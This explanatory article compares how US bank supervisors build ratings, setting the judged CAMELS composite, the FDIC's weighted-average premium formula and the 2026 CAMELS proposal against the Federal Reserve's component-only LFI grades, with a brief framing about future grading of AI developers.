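# One overall score or separate grades: how supervisory ratings are built, and which structure would suit AI developers

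## What supervisory ratings are and the three choices behind them

A supervisory rating is a grade that a public supervisor gives an institution after examining it and normally keeps confidential. Bank supervisors in the United States have graded banks on a common scale since 1979. Their system is officially the Uniform Financial Institutions Rating System, but almost everyone calls it CAMELS, after the initials of the six areas that examiners now grade: capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners give each area a component rating and the bank as a whole a single composite rating.

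In 2019 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, began grading the largest bank groups under a different system, the large financial institution (LFI) rating system. Each group receives three component ratings, expressed in words, and no composite. Anyone who wants an overall view has to read the profile, which is the full set of component ratings.

The two designs matter beyond banking because governments may come to examine and grade the developers of advanced AI systems. The risks of these systems are hard to add up, so a supervisor would have to decide whether to give each developer one overall score or separate grades with no total.

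### What supervisors and examiners do

A bank borrows from depositors, who can mostly withdraw their money at short notice, and lends much of it out for years. If too many loans go bad, or too many depositors leave at once, the bank can fail, and a public insurance fund then covers the insured deposits. Supervisors try to find weaknesses before a bank fails. Regulation means writing the rules for all banks, while supervision means examining each bank and judging whether its managers run it safely.

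Several agencies share this work. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises nationally chartered banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Federal Reserve divide the state-chartered banks between them, and state regulators supervise these banks too. The National Credit Union Administration covers credit unions. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026), puts the number of institutions under the four federal agencies at more than 8,500. To keep their methods aligned, the agencies belong to the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), which wrote CAMELS and recommends it to its members.

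An examiner is an agency employee who goes through a bank's books and questions its managers. According to the OCC, as reported by STL.News in *Fed Eases Examination Rules for Community Banks* (2026), a full on-site examination focuses on the competence of the managers, the quality of the bank's assets (above all its loans), and compliance with banking regulations. Examiners may also look into specialised areas such as information technology. They visit every 12 to 18 months, and between visits the agencies monitor the bank's financial reports remotely.

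An examination produces both findings and ratings. A finding concerns one problem, such as a weak check on who may approve large loans. The more serious kind, a "matter requiring attention", obliges the bank to correct something, while a supervisory observation does not. The National Law Review reported in *OCC and FDIC Finalize Rules to Refocus Bank Supervision* that in August 2026 the two agencies limited matters requiring attention to actual violations of banking law and imprudent practices that could reasonably be expected to materially harm the bank or the insurance fund. A rating combines many findings with the bank's financial figures into a judgment of a whole area or the whole bank.

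### Why they grade

The FFIEC's *Uniform Financial Institutions Rating System* (1996), the version of CAMELS that supervisors have used since 1997, gives reasons for adding a grade to an examiner's written report. Grades let the agencies record what kinds of problems a bank has and how severe they are. They help the agencies decide how much concern the bank warrants, and so where to send staff. Combined across thousands of banks, they also show whether the industry as a whole is getting sounder or weaker, which is useful to Congress as well as to the agencies.

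These purposes do not all call for the same kind of grade. One number per bank is convenient for sorting thousands of banks by urgency or plotting a trend over twenty years, but a supervisor needs the components to know what kind of problem a bank has. In 1996 the FFIEC added the sixth component, sensitivity to market risk (the danger that a change in interest rates, exchange rates or market prices will reduce a bank's earnings or capital). Several commenters objected that examiners already considered this risk under the other headings. The FFIEC agreed, and said that composite ratings should therefore not change. It still added the component, because no one could tell from a poor grade for earnings or liquidity that badly managed interest-rate exposure lay behind it. Examiners tried the revised system in 185 examinations between July and October 1996 and found few significant differences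 in ratings. This is the agencies' own account of a short trial, but it is consistent with the idea that a profile can become more informative without changing the composite.

The CAMELS scale runs from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and the FFIEC defines the two ends partly by "supervisory concern", so a rating describes the bank's condition and also indicates how closely the supervisor intends to watch it. For example, under rules that took effect in September 2026, a state-chartered bank supervised by the Federal Reserve can wait 18 months between examinations instead of 12 if it has less than $6 billion in assets and meets several other conditions. One of these, according to Sheppard's *Federal Reserve Expands 18-Month Examination Cycle Eligibility For Banks Under $6 Billion* (2026), is a rating of 1 or 2 for both the composite and management. The supervisor therefore checks one component separately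 even though it has an overall score.

The FFIEC's May 2026 proposal to revise CAMELS borrows a fuller account of what ratings do from Bergin and Stiroh (2021), who distinguish three channels. First, a bank's leaders learn from ratings what supervisors think of the bank. Second, ratings limit risk directly, because a low rating brings legal restrictions, including the possible loss of the "well managed" status that allows a bank to expand. Third, ratings give managers a reason to fix problems before the next examination. A detailed profile is useful for the first channel, but the second needs a definite answer that a lawyer can apply about whether the bank may do a certain thing. Much of the difficulty in designing a rating system comes from using the same grades for both purposes.

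### Who sees the grades

A bank's directors and senior managers see its ratings, but depositors, investors and journalists do not. The bank's leaders have not always seen the full set. The federal bank agencies began including component ratings in the examination reports they send to banks only in late 1996, after commenters on the revised CAMELS had asked for this.

The LFI rating system is confidential too. One commenter wanted the Federal Reserve to publish individual firms' component ratings, arguing that the public would benefit. The Board of Governors refused in its final rule, *Large Financial Institution Rating System; Regulations K and LL* (2018), because it wanted to preserve candour between supervisors and the firms they examine. The public gets only aggregate figures. The Federal Reserve's periodic supervision reports give the share of large firms with at least one deficient grade,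 without naming them.

Secrecy makes the two designs harder to judge, because an outsider cannot compare a particular bank's profile with its composite to see whether the examiners weighed the parts sensibly.

### The bank and the company that owns it

CAMELS applies to banks, the companies that take deposits and make loans. The LFI rating system applies to bank holding companies and covers the whole group on a consolidated basis. A bank holding company owns one or more banks and may also own a securities dealer or other financial businesses. JPMorgan Chase & Co. and Citigroup Inc., for example, are holding companies whose subsidiary banks hold customers' deposits.

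The Federal Reserve (2018) set the threshold for the new system at $100 billion in total assets for domestic holding companies, excluding savings and loan holding companies with large insurance or commercial businesses. It set the threshold at $50 billion for the US intermediate holding companies through which foreign banks hold their American subsidiaries. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell put the number of covered firms at 36 in a November 2025 memorandum.

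One group can therefore have two sets of grades. OCC examiners may give a national bank six numbers and a composite, while Federal Reserve staff give its parent three grades in words. The two sets can differ because different supervisors are assessing different things. For example, losses in a securities subsidiary may never appear in the bank's accounts. A low CAMELS rating for the bank can lead to restrictions on the whole group even if the parent's grades are good.

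| | CAMELS | LFI rating system |
|---|---|---|
| Institution rated | Individual banks, savings associations and credit unions of every size | Holding companies with $100 billion or more in assets; US intermediate holding companies of foreign banks with $50 billion or more |
| Components | Capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity, sensitivity to market risk | Capital planning and positions; liquidity risk management and positions; governance and controls |
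| Scale | Numbers, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) | Four grades in words, from "Broadly Meets Expectations" to "Deficient-2" |
| Composite rating | Yes, on the same scale of 1 to 5 | None |
| Who decides | Examiners of the bank's federal or state supervisor | Federal Reserve supervisory staff |

Since 2004 the Federal Reserve has rated holding companies under a third system, RFI, which covers risk management, financial condition and the impact that a group's other businesses could have on its banks. RFI uses numbers from 1 to 5 and includes a composite rating. It applied to every bank holding company until the LFI system replaced it for the largest groups, and smaller ones still receive RFI ratings. The Federal Reserve therefore dropped an existing composite when it decided not to give its largest groups one under LFI.

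### Three separate choices

A supervisor designing a rating system can make three decisions independently. Describing CAMELS as the numerical system and the LFI ratings as the qualitative one treats those decisions as one.

One choice is whether to issue a composite rating at all. The agencies behind CAMELS do, but the Federal Reserve does not under the LFI system. It left a composite out of the 2018 rule, though several commenters had asked for one, and did so again after inviting comment on the idea in 2025, when it proposed other changes to the system.

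Another choice is whether to write the grades as numbers or as words. The two formats overlap, because each CAMELS number stands for a description. A 2 for capital means a satisfactory level relative to the bank's risks, and a 3 means a less than satisfactory one. The LFI grades are written in words but run in a strict order from best to worst, and two of them have numerals in their names. The main difference is that readers are more likely to average six CAMELS numbers than to average "Conditionally Meets Expectations" with "Deficient-1".

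Law can tie the two decisions together by accident. Three provisions in the Federal Reserve's regulations, on foreign investments and on the activities of savings and loan holding companies, required a firm to hold a composite rating of 1 or 2. A firm with three grades in words could not meet that test, however sound it was, so the Federal Reserve had to rewrite all three provisions to cover firms with no composite and no numbers as well.

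The remaining choice is whether to set the composite rating by judgment or by formula. A formula would fix in advance how much each component counts, so anyone with the component ratings could calculate the composite. The simplest formula is an average. A hypothetical bank with a 5 for capital and a 1 for every other component would average 1.67, close to the best rating of 1, even though a 5 for capital means that the bank's survival is in doubt and it needs outside help immediately. The FFIEC expressly rules out averaging. Examiners decide how much weight to give each component, and that weight may differ from bank to bank.

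Examiners also use judgment a step earlier, when they set the component ratings, and the two systems are much alike in this. Some commenters on the 1996 revision complained that the factors were subjective. The FFIEC replied that subjectivity could not be eliminated, only applied reasonably by experienced people who know the institution. It also kept comparisons with similar banks out of the rating definitions because it feared that examiners would rely too heavily on statistics to justify a rating. Commenters on the LFI system pressed the Federal Reserve for more quantitative measures, hoping for greater consistency. The Federal Reserve answered that it would keep using such measures together with supervisory judgment.

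Supervisors have more numbers to work with on capital than in any other area, but even with capital, meeting the minimums doesn't guarantee a good rating. Under CAMELS, a bank can exceed every regulatory minimum and still get a 3 for capital if its risks call for more. Under the LFI system, a holding company can likewise meet the minimum requirements but fall short of expectations because of its particular risks. Stress tests, in which the Federal Reserve estimates a firm's losses in a severe recession, influence the capital rating but don't determine it.

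CAMELS and the LFI system therefore differ on the first two choices, composite and notation, but in both, examiners set the grades by judgment. Once the grades are set, the LFI system has one mechanical step, a decision rule (a stated rule that turns a profile into an outcome), which determines whether the firm counts as well managed.

Comparing the two systems directly gives only limited evidence about the effect of a composite, because they also differ in notation, in the number of components and grades, and in the kind of company they cover. If large holding companies fare worse under LFI ratings than their banks do under CAMELS, the missing composite may not be the reason. The change from RFI to LFI allows a closer comparison, since the Federal Reserve rated the same firms before and after, but it changed the scale, the components and the composite at the same time.

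## How examiners set the single CAMELS score

Examiners set a CAMELS composite using six component ratings, written definitions and some guidance on how to weigh the components against each other. Some earlier supervisors used a formula instead. According to *A New Supervisory System for Rating Banks* (Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 1978), each of the three federal bank agencies adopted its own rating system in the mid-1930s. One system scored a bank on management, loans, securities, capital, deposit growth and earnings, and combined the scores using fixed weights. Examiners could not adjust the total for anything the six scores missed, which made it hard to interpret as a measure of one bank's condition or as a comparison between banks. These early systems began to fall out of favour in the 1940s.

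In May 1978 the agencies announced a joint system, which the FFIEC adopted the following year. Examiners rated five components (sensitivity to market risk was added later) and then judged the bank's overall condition independently. They could consider factors outside the components, such as the local economy, the trend in the bank's results and its ties to a holding company. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York conceded that the five component ratings and the overall rating were an attempt to quantify a very complex judgment. It expected examiners to rate consistently by matching each bank's circumstances to shared definitions.

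### The five composite grades

The FFIEC rewrote those definitions in 1996, as follows.

| Composite | Condition of the bank | Component ratings | Supervisor's response | Prospect of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sound in every respect; any weaknesses are minor | Generally all 1 or 2 | No cause for concern | Not mentioned |
| 2 | Fundamentally sound; moderate weaknesses that the board and managers are able and willing to correct | Generally none worse than 3 | Informal and limited | Not mentioned |
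| 3 | Moderate to severe weaknesses; managers may lack the ability or willingness to correct them in time | Generally none worse than 4 | More than normal supervision, possibly with enforcement action | Unlikely |
| 4 | Generally unsafe and unsound; managers are not resolving serious problems | No limit | Close attention, in most cases with formal enforcement action | A distinct possibility |
| 5 | Extremely unsafe and unsound; problems beyond managers' ability or willingness to control | No limit | Ongoing attention; the bank needs immediate outside help | Highly probable |

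A downgrade from a composite rating of 2 to 3 moves a bank from informal supervision to possible enforcement action, and it depends heavily on how examiners judge the bank's managers. Two banks with similar loan problems can get different composite ratings if examiners trust one bank's managers to fix the problems and doubt the other's.

The definitions of the grades have changed over time. In 1978 a composite of 4 meant that the potential for failure was present but "not pronounced". Since 1997 it has meant that failure is a distinct possibility unless the bank's problems are resolved. A count of banks rated 4 over several decades therefore combines slightly different definitions.

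### How far the composite can depart from the components

Under the 1996 definitions, the composite is generally at most one grade better than the worst component, which summarizes the three limits in the table. If *w* is the worst component rating and *C* is the composite, then usually *C* ≥ *w* − 1. A bank with a 4 in any area will not normally get a composite better than 3, however good its other grades are. The earlier example of a bank with a 5 for capital and a 1 for everything else would normally get a composite of 4 or 5.

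The FFIEC deliberately made these limits soft. Its July 1996 draft required every component to be a 1 or a 2 for a composite of 1, and allowed no component worse than 4 for a composite of 3. Only the limit for a composite of 2 was qualified, with "normally". Some commenters wanted the definitions to better convey examiners' flexibility, and the final version uses "generally" in all three limits. An examiner can therefore go outside them for an unusual bank.

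The limits make it hard for a bank with a bad component rating to get a good composite, but they do not restrict how much worse the composite can be than the components. For that, the FFIEC gives only a general expectation that the composite will bear "a close relationship" to the component ratings.

In the July draft, the FFIEC also explained that a composite may incorporate any factor with a significant bearing on the institution's soundness, and that it is "therefore" not an arithmetic average. An average of the six component ratings could not reflect a factor outside those components. The final text keeps both statements but separates them, which makes the connection harder to see.

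*Composite Rating and Supervisory Actions*, an old FDIC training module for bank directors, shows how the composite can depend on a fact outside the six component ratings. A fictional bank, First State Bank, has a 3 for capital, asset quality, management and earnings, and a 2 for liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Directors taking the course quite often choose a composite of 4, but the examiners' answer is 3. The module describes the problems as serious but probably not yet severe enough for a 4 because they appear to be relatively new, which the six ratings do not show. The example also shows that bankers and examiners using the same definitions can give the same bank grades with quite different consequences.

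### Special consideration for Management

Examiners can change the weight of most components from bank to bank, but under the FFIEC's 1996 text, Management receives "special consideration" in every bank's composite. The FFIEC reasoned that a bank's overall risk, and the amount of supervision it needs, depend on whether its managers can respond to changing conditions and to the risks of new activities or products.

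The judgment of management makes the composite partly a forecast. Capital and earnings mostly reflect a bank's past, while assessing its managers also means judging how the bank will cope with future events. The FDIC's module tells directors that weak oversight can affect every part of a bank and that examiners factor Management in "very heavily". It says examiners typically emphasise asset quality too, because bad loans reduce interest income, raise collection costs and may force the bank to find more capital.

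The FFIEC did not assign a numerical weight to the "special consideration" given to the Management rating. The text can be read as letting that rating break a tie between two plausible composites or as letting it determine the composite.

### The formula the FDIC uses for insurance premiums

The FDIC does put figures on the components, for a different purpose. Banks pay premiums, called assessments, into the fund that protects insured deposits, and riskier banks pay more. To set the premium, the FDIC takes a weighted average of the same six component ratings, using these weights:

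| Component | Weight |
|---|---|
| Capital adequacy | 25% |
| Asset quality | 20% |
| Management | 25% |
| Earnings | 10% |
| Liquidity | 10% |
| Sensitivity to market risk | 10% |

The method applies to "established small" banks, which generally have less than $10 billion in assets and at least five years of federal insurance. In a board memorandum, the FDIC (2016) counted 6,080 of them among the 6,191 institutions it insured at the end of 2015, so the method covers nearly all US banks by number.

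Until 2016 the FDIC sorted these banks into four risk categories and used the formula only in the safest category. It now uses the formula for all of them. Under the regulation, which LegalFix's *Section 327.16* reproduces, the FDIC multiplies the weighted average and seven financial ratios by a pricing multiplier each. It then adds the results to a uniform amount:

initial rate = uniform amount + (multiplier × weighted average of components) + the sum of (multiplier × ratio) over seven financial ratios

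The financial measures are based on a statistical model of how likely banks are to fail within three years. The FDIC applies the composite last, capping the premium rate for banks rated 1 or 2 and setting a minimum for those rated 3, 4 or 5. A small bank's premium can therefore depend on two summaries of the same six grades, one that the FDIC calculates and one that an examiner judges. A community bankers' comment letter, Independent Banker's *Comment Letter to the Fed and FDIC on RFI Concerning CAMELS Ratings*, describes both as important determinants of the rate, so any downgrade can directly cost a bank money.

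For larger banks the FDIC uses a scorecard, which turns a weighted average of CAMELS ratings between 1 and 3.5 into a score between 25 and 100. CustomsMobile's *Appendix B to Subpart A of Part 327* gives the equation, in which *C* is the weighted average and *S* the score:

*S* = 25 + (20/3) × (*C*² − 1)

Because the equation squares the average, each step down adds more points than the one before. Moving from 1 to 2 adds 20 points, and moving from 2 to 3 adds about 33. The FDIC thus treats a decline in a weak bank as more serious than the same decline in a strong one. But it squares the grades only after averaging them, so one bad grade adds as many points as several middling ones that produce the same average.

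### Why the average and the composite can differ

Suppose a bank has a 1 for capital, a 3 for management and a 2 for everything else. Its weighted average is:

(0.25 × 1) + (0.20 × 2) + (0.25 × 3) + (0.10 × 2) + (0.10 × 2) + (0.10 × 2) = 2.0

Capital and Management have equal weights, so the strong capital rating exactly cancels the weak management rating. A formula that lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another is called a compensatory rule. The FDIC's formula gives this bank the same score as one with a 2 in every area.

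An examiner may assign it a composite of 2, since no component is worse than 3, or a composite of 3. But the definitions give strong reasons for a 3. A composite of 2 requires that risk management be satisfactory and that managers be able and willing to correct any weaknesses. A 3 for Management means that the bank's managers need to improve or that its risk management is less than satisfactory, which is close to the wording for a composite of 3. The "special consideration" given to Management also favors a 3. The examiner could reasonably conclude that the bank's current capital is the result of past decisions and gives little assurance about the present managers' future decisions.

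An examiner could also justify a 2 if the management problem is narrow and the directors have already begun to fix it. Ample capital gives them time, and the bank still fits the description of "fundamentally sound". The choice depends on evidence about this particular bank that the six component ratings do not contain.

The gap can be much wider. All three of these hypothetical banks have a weighted average of 2.0:

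| Capital | Asset quality | Management | Earnings | Liquidity | Market risk | Weighted average | Likely composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 or 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 4 or 5 |

A real bank is unlikely to have a 5 for capital and a 1 for earnings, but the example shows how an average can hide a serious weakness. The FDIC's formula partly guards against this because the premium also depends on financial ratios, and a bank with a composite of 4 or 5 pays at least a minimum rate. The composite in effect corrects the average, which it could not do if examiners also calculated it as an average.

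### Counting one weakness more than once

The dispute over Management is partly about double counting, which occurs when a single weakness lowers several component ratings, or both a component rating and the composite. This can happen under the 1996 text because examiners consider managers' ability to "identify, measure, monitor, and control" risks in every component, consider it again in Management, and then give Management special consideration in the composite. Findings from specialty reviews, such as examinations of information systems or consumer compliance, can also affect both Management and the composite.

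Commenters complained in 1996 that the factors overlapped. The FFIEC agreed that there was some redundancy but rejected the term "double counting" and called the overlap "a balanced assessment" of how one factor can affect several areas. It gave the example of bad loans, which affect asset quality, capital and earnings. It did remove compliance with laws and regulations from every component except Management.

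The reply is convincing for bad loans. They reduce a bank's income and use up its capital, so the three lower ratings describe three real effects. The reply is less convincing for a poorly documented policy. If an examiner marks down Liquidity because the liquidity policy is out of date, and marks down Management for the same reason, the second rating adds no new information about the bank.

With a formula, it is easy to calculate the effect of counting one weakness in several ratings. A weakness that moves management from 2 to 3 raises the FDIC's weighted average by 0.25. If it also moves asset quality and liquidity from 2 to 3, the average rises by 0.55 in total. An advantage of judgment is that an examiner setting a composite can notice the repetition and allow for it.

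### The 2026 proposal to reduce Management's influence

On 19 May 2026 the FFIEC proposed what Morgan Lewis calls the first major revision of CAMELS since 1996. Bankers had complained that examiners gave Management too much weight in the composite rating. The agencies analysed ratings from 2000 to 2025, and the FFIEC reported that composite and component ratings generally moved together, though the correlation varied considerably over time. The analysis suggested that Management had been the most influential component, particularly in recent years.

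The FFIEC's notice reports this finding without giving the method or the size of the effect. Examiners had instructions to give Management special consideration, so Management's influence may simply reflect those instructions. The 1996 list of factors for Management also includes "the overall performance of the institution and its risk profile". When the whole bank is weak, that factor lowers the Management rating too, so the Management and composite ratings would move together even if Management had no influence on the composite. The finding is consistent with the bankers' complaint, but showing that the weight was excessive would require evidence on whether the Management rating helps to identify the banks that later get into trouble.

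The FFIEC proposes several connected changes:

- It would delete the sentence on special consideration, so that examiners take what it calls a more balanced approach to all six components.
- It would cut four factors from the Management component. Three concern depth and succession, responsiveness to auditors and supervisors, and willingness to serve the community's banking needs. The fourth is the bank's overall performance, which the FFIEC considers redundant.
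- Examiners would generally give Management a 3 or worse only if poor risk management results in "material financial risk" to the bank. They could also do so for unreliable financial or regulatory reporting, failure to safeguard assets, or significant violations of law.
- Findings from specialty reviews would count only if they affect the bank's overall financial condition, represent material financial risk or reflect significant violations.
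- The other five components would lose their broad language on managing risk and refer to specific practices instead. For liquidity, for example, examiners would look at contingency funding plans and cash flow forecasts.
- Examiners could go beyond the listed factors only in exceptional circumstances or because of evolving business practices, and they would have to document why.

The last three changes would reduce double counting most directly, because they limit the number of places where an examiner can record the same weakness. In question 10, the FFIEC asks whether the changes effectively stop a single finding from lowering several ratings, and whether keeping legal compliance within Management could still cause double counting.

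The 2026 proposal would also remove two sentences from the 1996 text, a change the FFIEC's explanation does not mention. One states that the composite is not an arithmetic average. The other allows the composite to incorporate any factor with a significant bearing on soundness, which was the original reason for not averaging. The proposal does not introduce a formula, examiners could still give some components more weight than others, and the soft limits would stay. But the FFIEC would be removing its clearest statement that the composite can reflect more than the components do.

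In Question 6, the FFIEC goes further and asks whether it should set an expectation that no single component drives the composite, and whether examiners should have to give additional justification when one does. Such a rule could restrain an examiner who lets a minor management problem decide the composite. But it would conflict with the soft limits, which exist to let one very bad component hold the composite down. An examiner who gave a composite of 4 to a bank with a 5 for capital would be following the definitions but would still have to give extra justification. Question 7 is narrower and avoids this conflict. There the FFIEC asks whether a Management rating worse than 2 should be rare, and require additional justification, when every other component is satisfactory.

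Question 7 describes a bank with a 1 for capital, a 3 for Management and a 2 elsewhere. Under the proposed text, Management would normally be a 2 if the bank's management problem posed no material financial risk and none of the other grounds applied. The weighted average would then fall from 2.0 to 1.75, and the composite would very probably be 2. If the problem posed a material financial risk, the result could be harsher than it is now, because the proposed definition of a composite of 2 describes weaknesses that generally do not result in such risk, while the definition of a 3 covers inadequate risk management that does. A 3 for Management would become rarer, but one based on material financial risk would be a stronger reason for a composite of 3.

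The FFIEC's proposal would change the rating definitions but not the FDIC's premium formula, which gives Management a 25 per cent weight under a separate regulation. Management could therefore lose its special place in the composite but keep its large share of the premium calculation.

### What counts as material financial risk

Much of the proposal depends on the phrase "material financial risk", which the proposed definitions use repeatedly but don't define. An examiner would have to decide how large, how likely and how soon a possible loss must be to qualify. For example, a bank with poor cybersecurity may have lost nothing so far but still face a severe loss next year. One examiner could call that a material financial risk, and another a weakness of process. The FFIEC leaves part of the threshold open, asking in question 5 what level of specialty review findings should affect the ratings.

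The phrase matters because the FFIEC wants ratings to depend less on examiners' views of policies and paperwork. ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposed changes to CAMELS rating system* (2026) describes a shift in emphasis from policies, procedures and documentation to material financial risks. If examiners can interpret the new threshold very differently, some of the discretion that bankers dislike will move from the Management rating to decisions about what counts as "material".

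Others worry that examiners will react too late. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CAMELS Reform Arrives* (2026) says critics may argue that supervision inevitably involves qualitative judgments and that less emphasis on management weaknesses could make it less effective. A commentator in Bank Director's *Examiners Will Dial Back on Management in Ratings Revamp* expects examiners to look more at "lagging indicators", figures that worsen only after a problem has taken hold. He advises managers not to become complacent about cybersecurity, operational resilience and succession planning.

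The proposed definitions for the lowest grades give this concern some support. A composite of 4 would require "deficient" financial performance, and a 5 "critically deficient" performance. Weak risk management could not justify a 4 without visible financial deterioration or material financial risk. A low composite gives less warning when its definition depends more on results that have already appeared.

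The FFIEC acknowledges part of this drawback. It accepts that managers may neglect risk practices that no longer affect their ratings, that delay in fixing a problem could lead to losses, and that the ratings could become less informative, though it considers this unlikely. It expects the drawbacks to be modest and argues that the current system has drawbacks too. Immaterial paperwork takes time away from serious risks, and an overemphasis on process may have kept some of those risks from showing in the ratings. Low ratings can also reduce lending. The FFIEC cites Kupiec and colleagues (2017), who found substantially lower loan growth at banks after a downgrade. If a documentation problem caused the downgrade, borrowers may have received less credit because of a weakness that never threatened the bank.

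That argument is strongest for trivial findings and weakest for serious control failures that have not yet produced a loss. Defining "material financial risk" to include likely future losses would answer much of the criticism and keep some of the forward-looking judgment that "special consideration" was meant to secure. The comment period closed on 17 August 2026. The FFIEC had not published a final version by early October, so examiners still apply the 1996 text.

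## The Federal Reserve's grades in words, without an overall rating

Since 1979, the Federal Reserve has rated the companies that own banks. Its first system, BOPEC, focused on the individual companies in a group and on the group's combined capital and earnings. In January 2005 the Fed replaced BOPEC with RFI/C(D), usually shortened to RFI, because its examiners were spending more time on how a company manages risk and less on its past results.

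### The earlier system and its composite

Each letter in RFI/C(D) stands for a numerical grade. The Federal Reserve's *Bank Holding Company Rating System* (2004) defines them as follows.

| Letter | Subject of the grade | Separate grades beneath it |
|---|---|---|
| R | Risk management | Oversight by the board and senior managers; policies, procedures and limits; risk monitoring and information systems; internal controls |
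| F | Financial condition of the whole group | Capital; asset quality; earnings; liquidity |
| I | Impact: the likelihood that the group's other businesses will seriously harm its banks | None |
| C | Composite | None |
| D | Depository institutions: generally the same rating that the banks' own supervisor gave | None |

A large holding company could therefore receive 13 numerical ratings. As with CAMELS, examiners set the composite by judgment rather than by averaging the components. Some commenters in 2004 worried that this discretion, together with the overlap between components, would give one factor too much weight. The Federal Reserve replied that examiners would give each factor proportionate weight.

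Under the Federal Reserve's *SR 19-4 / CA 19-3*, a holding company with a simple business and less than $3 billion in assets receives only a composite rating and a risk management rating, both based on the ratings of its main bank. For the largest groups, the Federal Reserve dropped the composite and kept only the component ratings. It supervises just a few dozen of these groups, so it has little need for a single number to sort them.

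### Three components in place of thirteen numbers

After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, the Federal Reserve built a separate supervision programme for large firms around three subjects: capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. RFI did not fit this programme well because capital and liquidity were only two of the four grades beneath F, so the results of a major annual review of a firm's capital could be recorded two levels below the composite. In August 2017 the Federal Reserve proposed a new system that rated each of the three subjects separately.

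The Board of Governors adopted the LFI rule in November 2018, and it took effect on 1 February 2019. The proposal covered domestic holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. The Board raised that threshold to $100 billion after Congress raised the threshold for stricter regulation of large banks in 2018. A firm leaves the rating system once its assets average less than $95 billion over four quarters. The firms that pose the greatest risk to financial stability, including eight domestic groups such as JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup, were due to receive their first LFI ratings in early 2019, and the others a year later.

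The Federal Reserve defines the three components as follows:

- **Capital planning and positions** covers how well a firm works out the capital it needs, and whether it has enough to meet the rules and keep operating under stress.
- **Liquidity risk management and positions** covers the same two questions for liquidity, meaning the cash and easily sold assets that a firm needs to pay what it owes on time.
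- **Governance and controls** covers the board of directors, the managers of the business lines, independent risk management and internal audit. For the eight domestic groups it also covers recovery planning, which is how the firm would restore itself after heavy losses without extraordinary government support.

Asset quality and earnings no longer have separate grades, though examiners consider them within each component. The Federal Reserve also dropped the smaller grades beneath R and F. The Financial Services Roundtable (2017), which represented large financial companies, asked it to keep such grades, arguing that they would help examiners rate consistently and help firms locate their problems. The Board refused because it considers the strength of a firm's capital inseparable from the quality of its capital planning. It said firms would get more specific feedback from examiners during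 the year.

Each LFI component therefore combines separate judgments into one grade, as an overall rating does. A firm can get a Deficient-1 for capital because its planning is poor, because its projected capital is too low, or both, and the grade alone doesn't show which. An LFI profile has no overall rating, but it is also less detailed than an RFI profile.

Examiners must still weigh the elements within each component by their effect on the firm's safety. One significant deficiency in managing an important business line can be enough for a Deficient-1 in governance and controls, even if the firm meets expectations in every other respect. The Federal Reserve also allows examiners to count the same deficiency in more than one component, so double counting remains a problem.

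### What the four grades mean

| Grade | Condition of the firm | What repair involves | Supervisor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly Meets Expectations | Strong enough to remain safe and sound through a range of conditions; may have problems to correct, but these are unlikely to threaten it | Correcting individual problems | Normal supervision |
| Conditionally Meets Expectations | Certain material weaknesses may put its future safety at risk if it does not resolve them in time | No material change to the firm's business model, finances, governance or controls | Close monitoring against an agreed timeframe |
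| Deficient-1 | Deficiencies put its future safety at significant risk, though they do not materially threaten its current condition | Typically a material change of that kind | Strong presumption of informal or formal enforcement action |
| Deficient-2 | Deficiencies threaten its safety now or have already made it unsafe | Comprehensive corrective measures at once, and proof that its contingency plans are sufficient | Strong presumption of formal enforcement action |

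Whether a firm is rated Conditionally Meets or Deficient-1 depends on how serious its weakness is and how much the firm would have to change to fix it. The choice between the two Deficient grades depends mainly on whether the danger is still in the future or already present.

A firm with a Deficient-1 that needs approval to expand has to show that it is making sustained progress on its problems and that the new activity will not worsen them or distract it from fixing them. A firm with a Deficient-2 is unlikely to get approval. Under the 2018 rule, a firm with either grade in any component also lost its "well managed" status. The Board relaxed that test in 2025.

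### A grade that depends on a repair

Conditionally Meets Expectations is the grade least like a point on a scale. Suppose a holding company needs four days to collect figures on the cash available across its subsidiaries, which would be too slow if lenders began to withdraw. A 2 or 3 for liquidity would show only how serious examiners consider the weakness. With a Conditionally Meets, the Federal Reserve tells the firm that it has found a specific material weakness, which it believes the firm can fix without reorganising itself. The two then work out a timeframe.

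Under the rule, a firm that fixes the problem in time and has no new material problems will in most cases move up to Broadly Meets. If it fails, it will most likely drop to Deficient-1, because the Federal Reserve treats the failure as evidence that the firm lacks the capabilities to stay safe under stress. The grade is therefore a test of the firm's managers, who know in advance how the supervisor will interpret the result. Examiners can also give a Deficient-1 without this intermediate step if a problem is serious enough.

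In the proposal the grade was called "Satisfactory Watch", and a firm generally had no more than 18 months to resolve its problems. Large banks disliked the deadline. The Financial Services Roundtable pointed out that a firm may need a full annual cycle to show that a repair works, after which examiners have to test it. It wanted a permanent category for moderate but manageable problems, and it wanted examiners to use the grade rarely, because firms would do whatever it took to fix the problem and avoid a Deficient-1, neglecting more useful work. The Clearing House, an association of large banks, supported the new system but wanted clearer criteria for moving firms into and out of the grade (*TCH Supports Fed Proposals on New Rating System for LFIs*, 2018).

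The Board removed the 18-month limit, but a firm still cannot stay in the category indefinitely. The timeframe now depends on the problem, and changes to information technology may take longer if the firm controls the risk in the meantime. The Board also clarified what it means to resolve a problem in the normal course of business. The proposed definition excluded repairs that needed material changes to, or investments in, a firm's governance or controls. The final definition excludes only repairs that need a material change, so a repair that needs a large investment but no such change can now qualify.

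These changes make the grade fairer to firms whose repairs are slow but genuine, and also less strict. A firm that has nearly fixed one problem can keep the grade when examiners find another, as long as the new problem isn't part of a deeper pattern, so in principle it could keep the grade for years. Only the firm and its supervisors know the deadline, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Federal Reserve enforces it.

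### Why the Board left out a composite

The Federal Reserve gave three reasons for not issuing a composite rating: the component ratings already communicate its assessment and the consequences in each core area, a composite would be unlikely to add information, and it could weaken the effect of the components. The third concern is presumably that a firm's directors might see an acceptable composite and pay less attention to a bad component rating.

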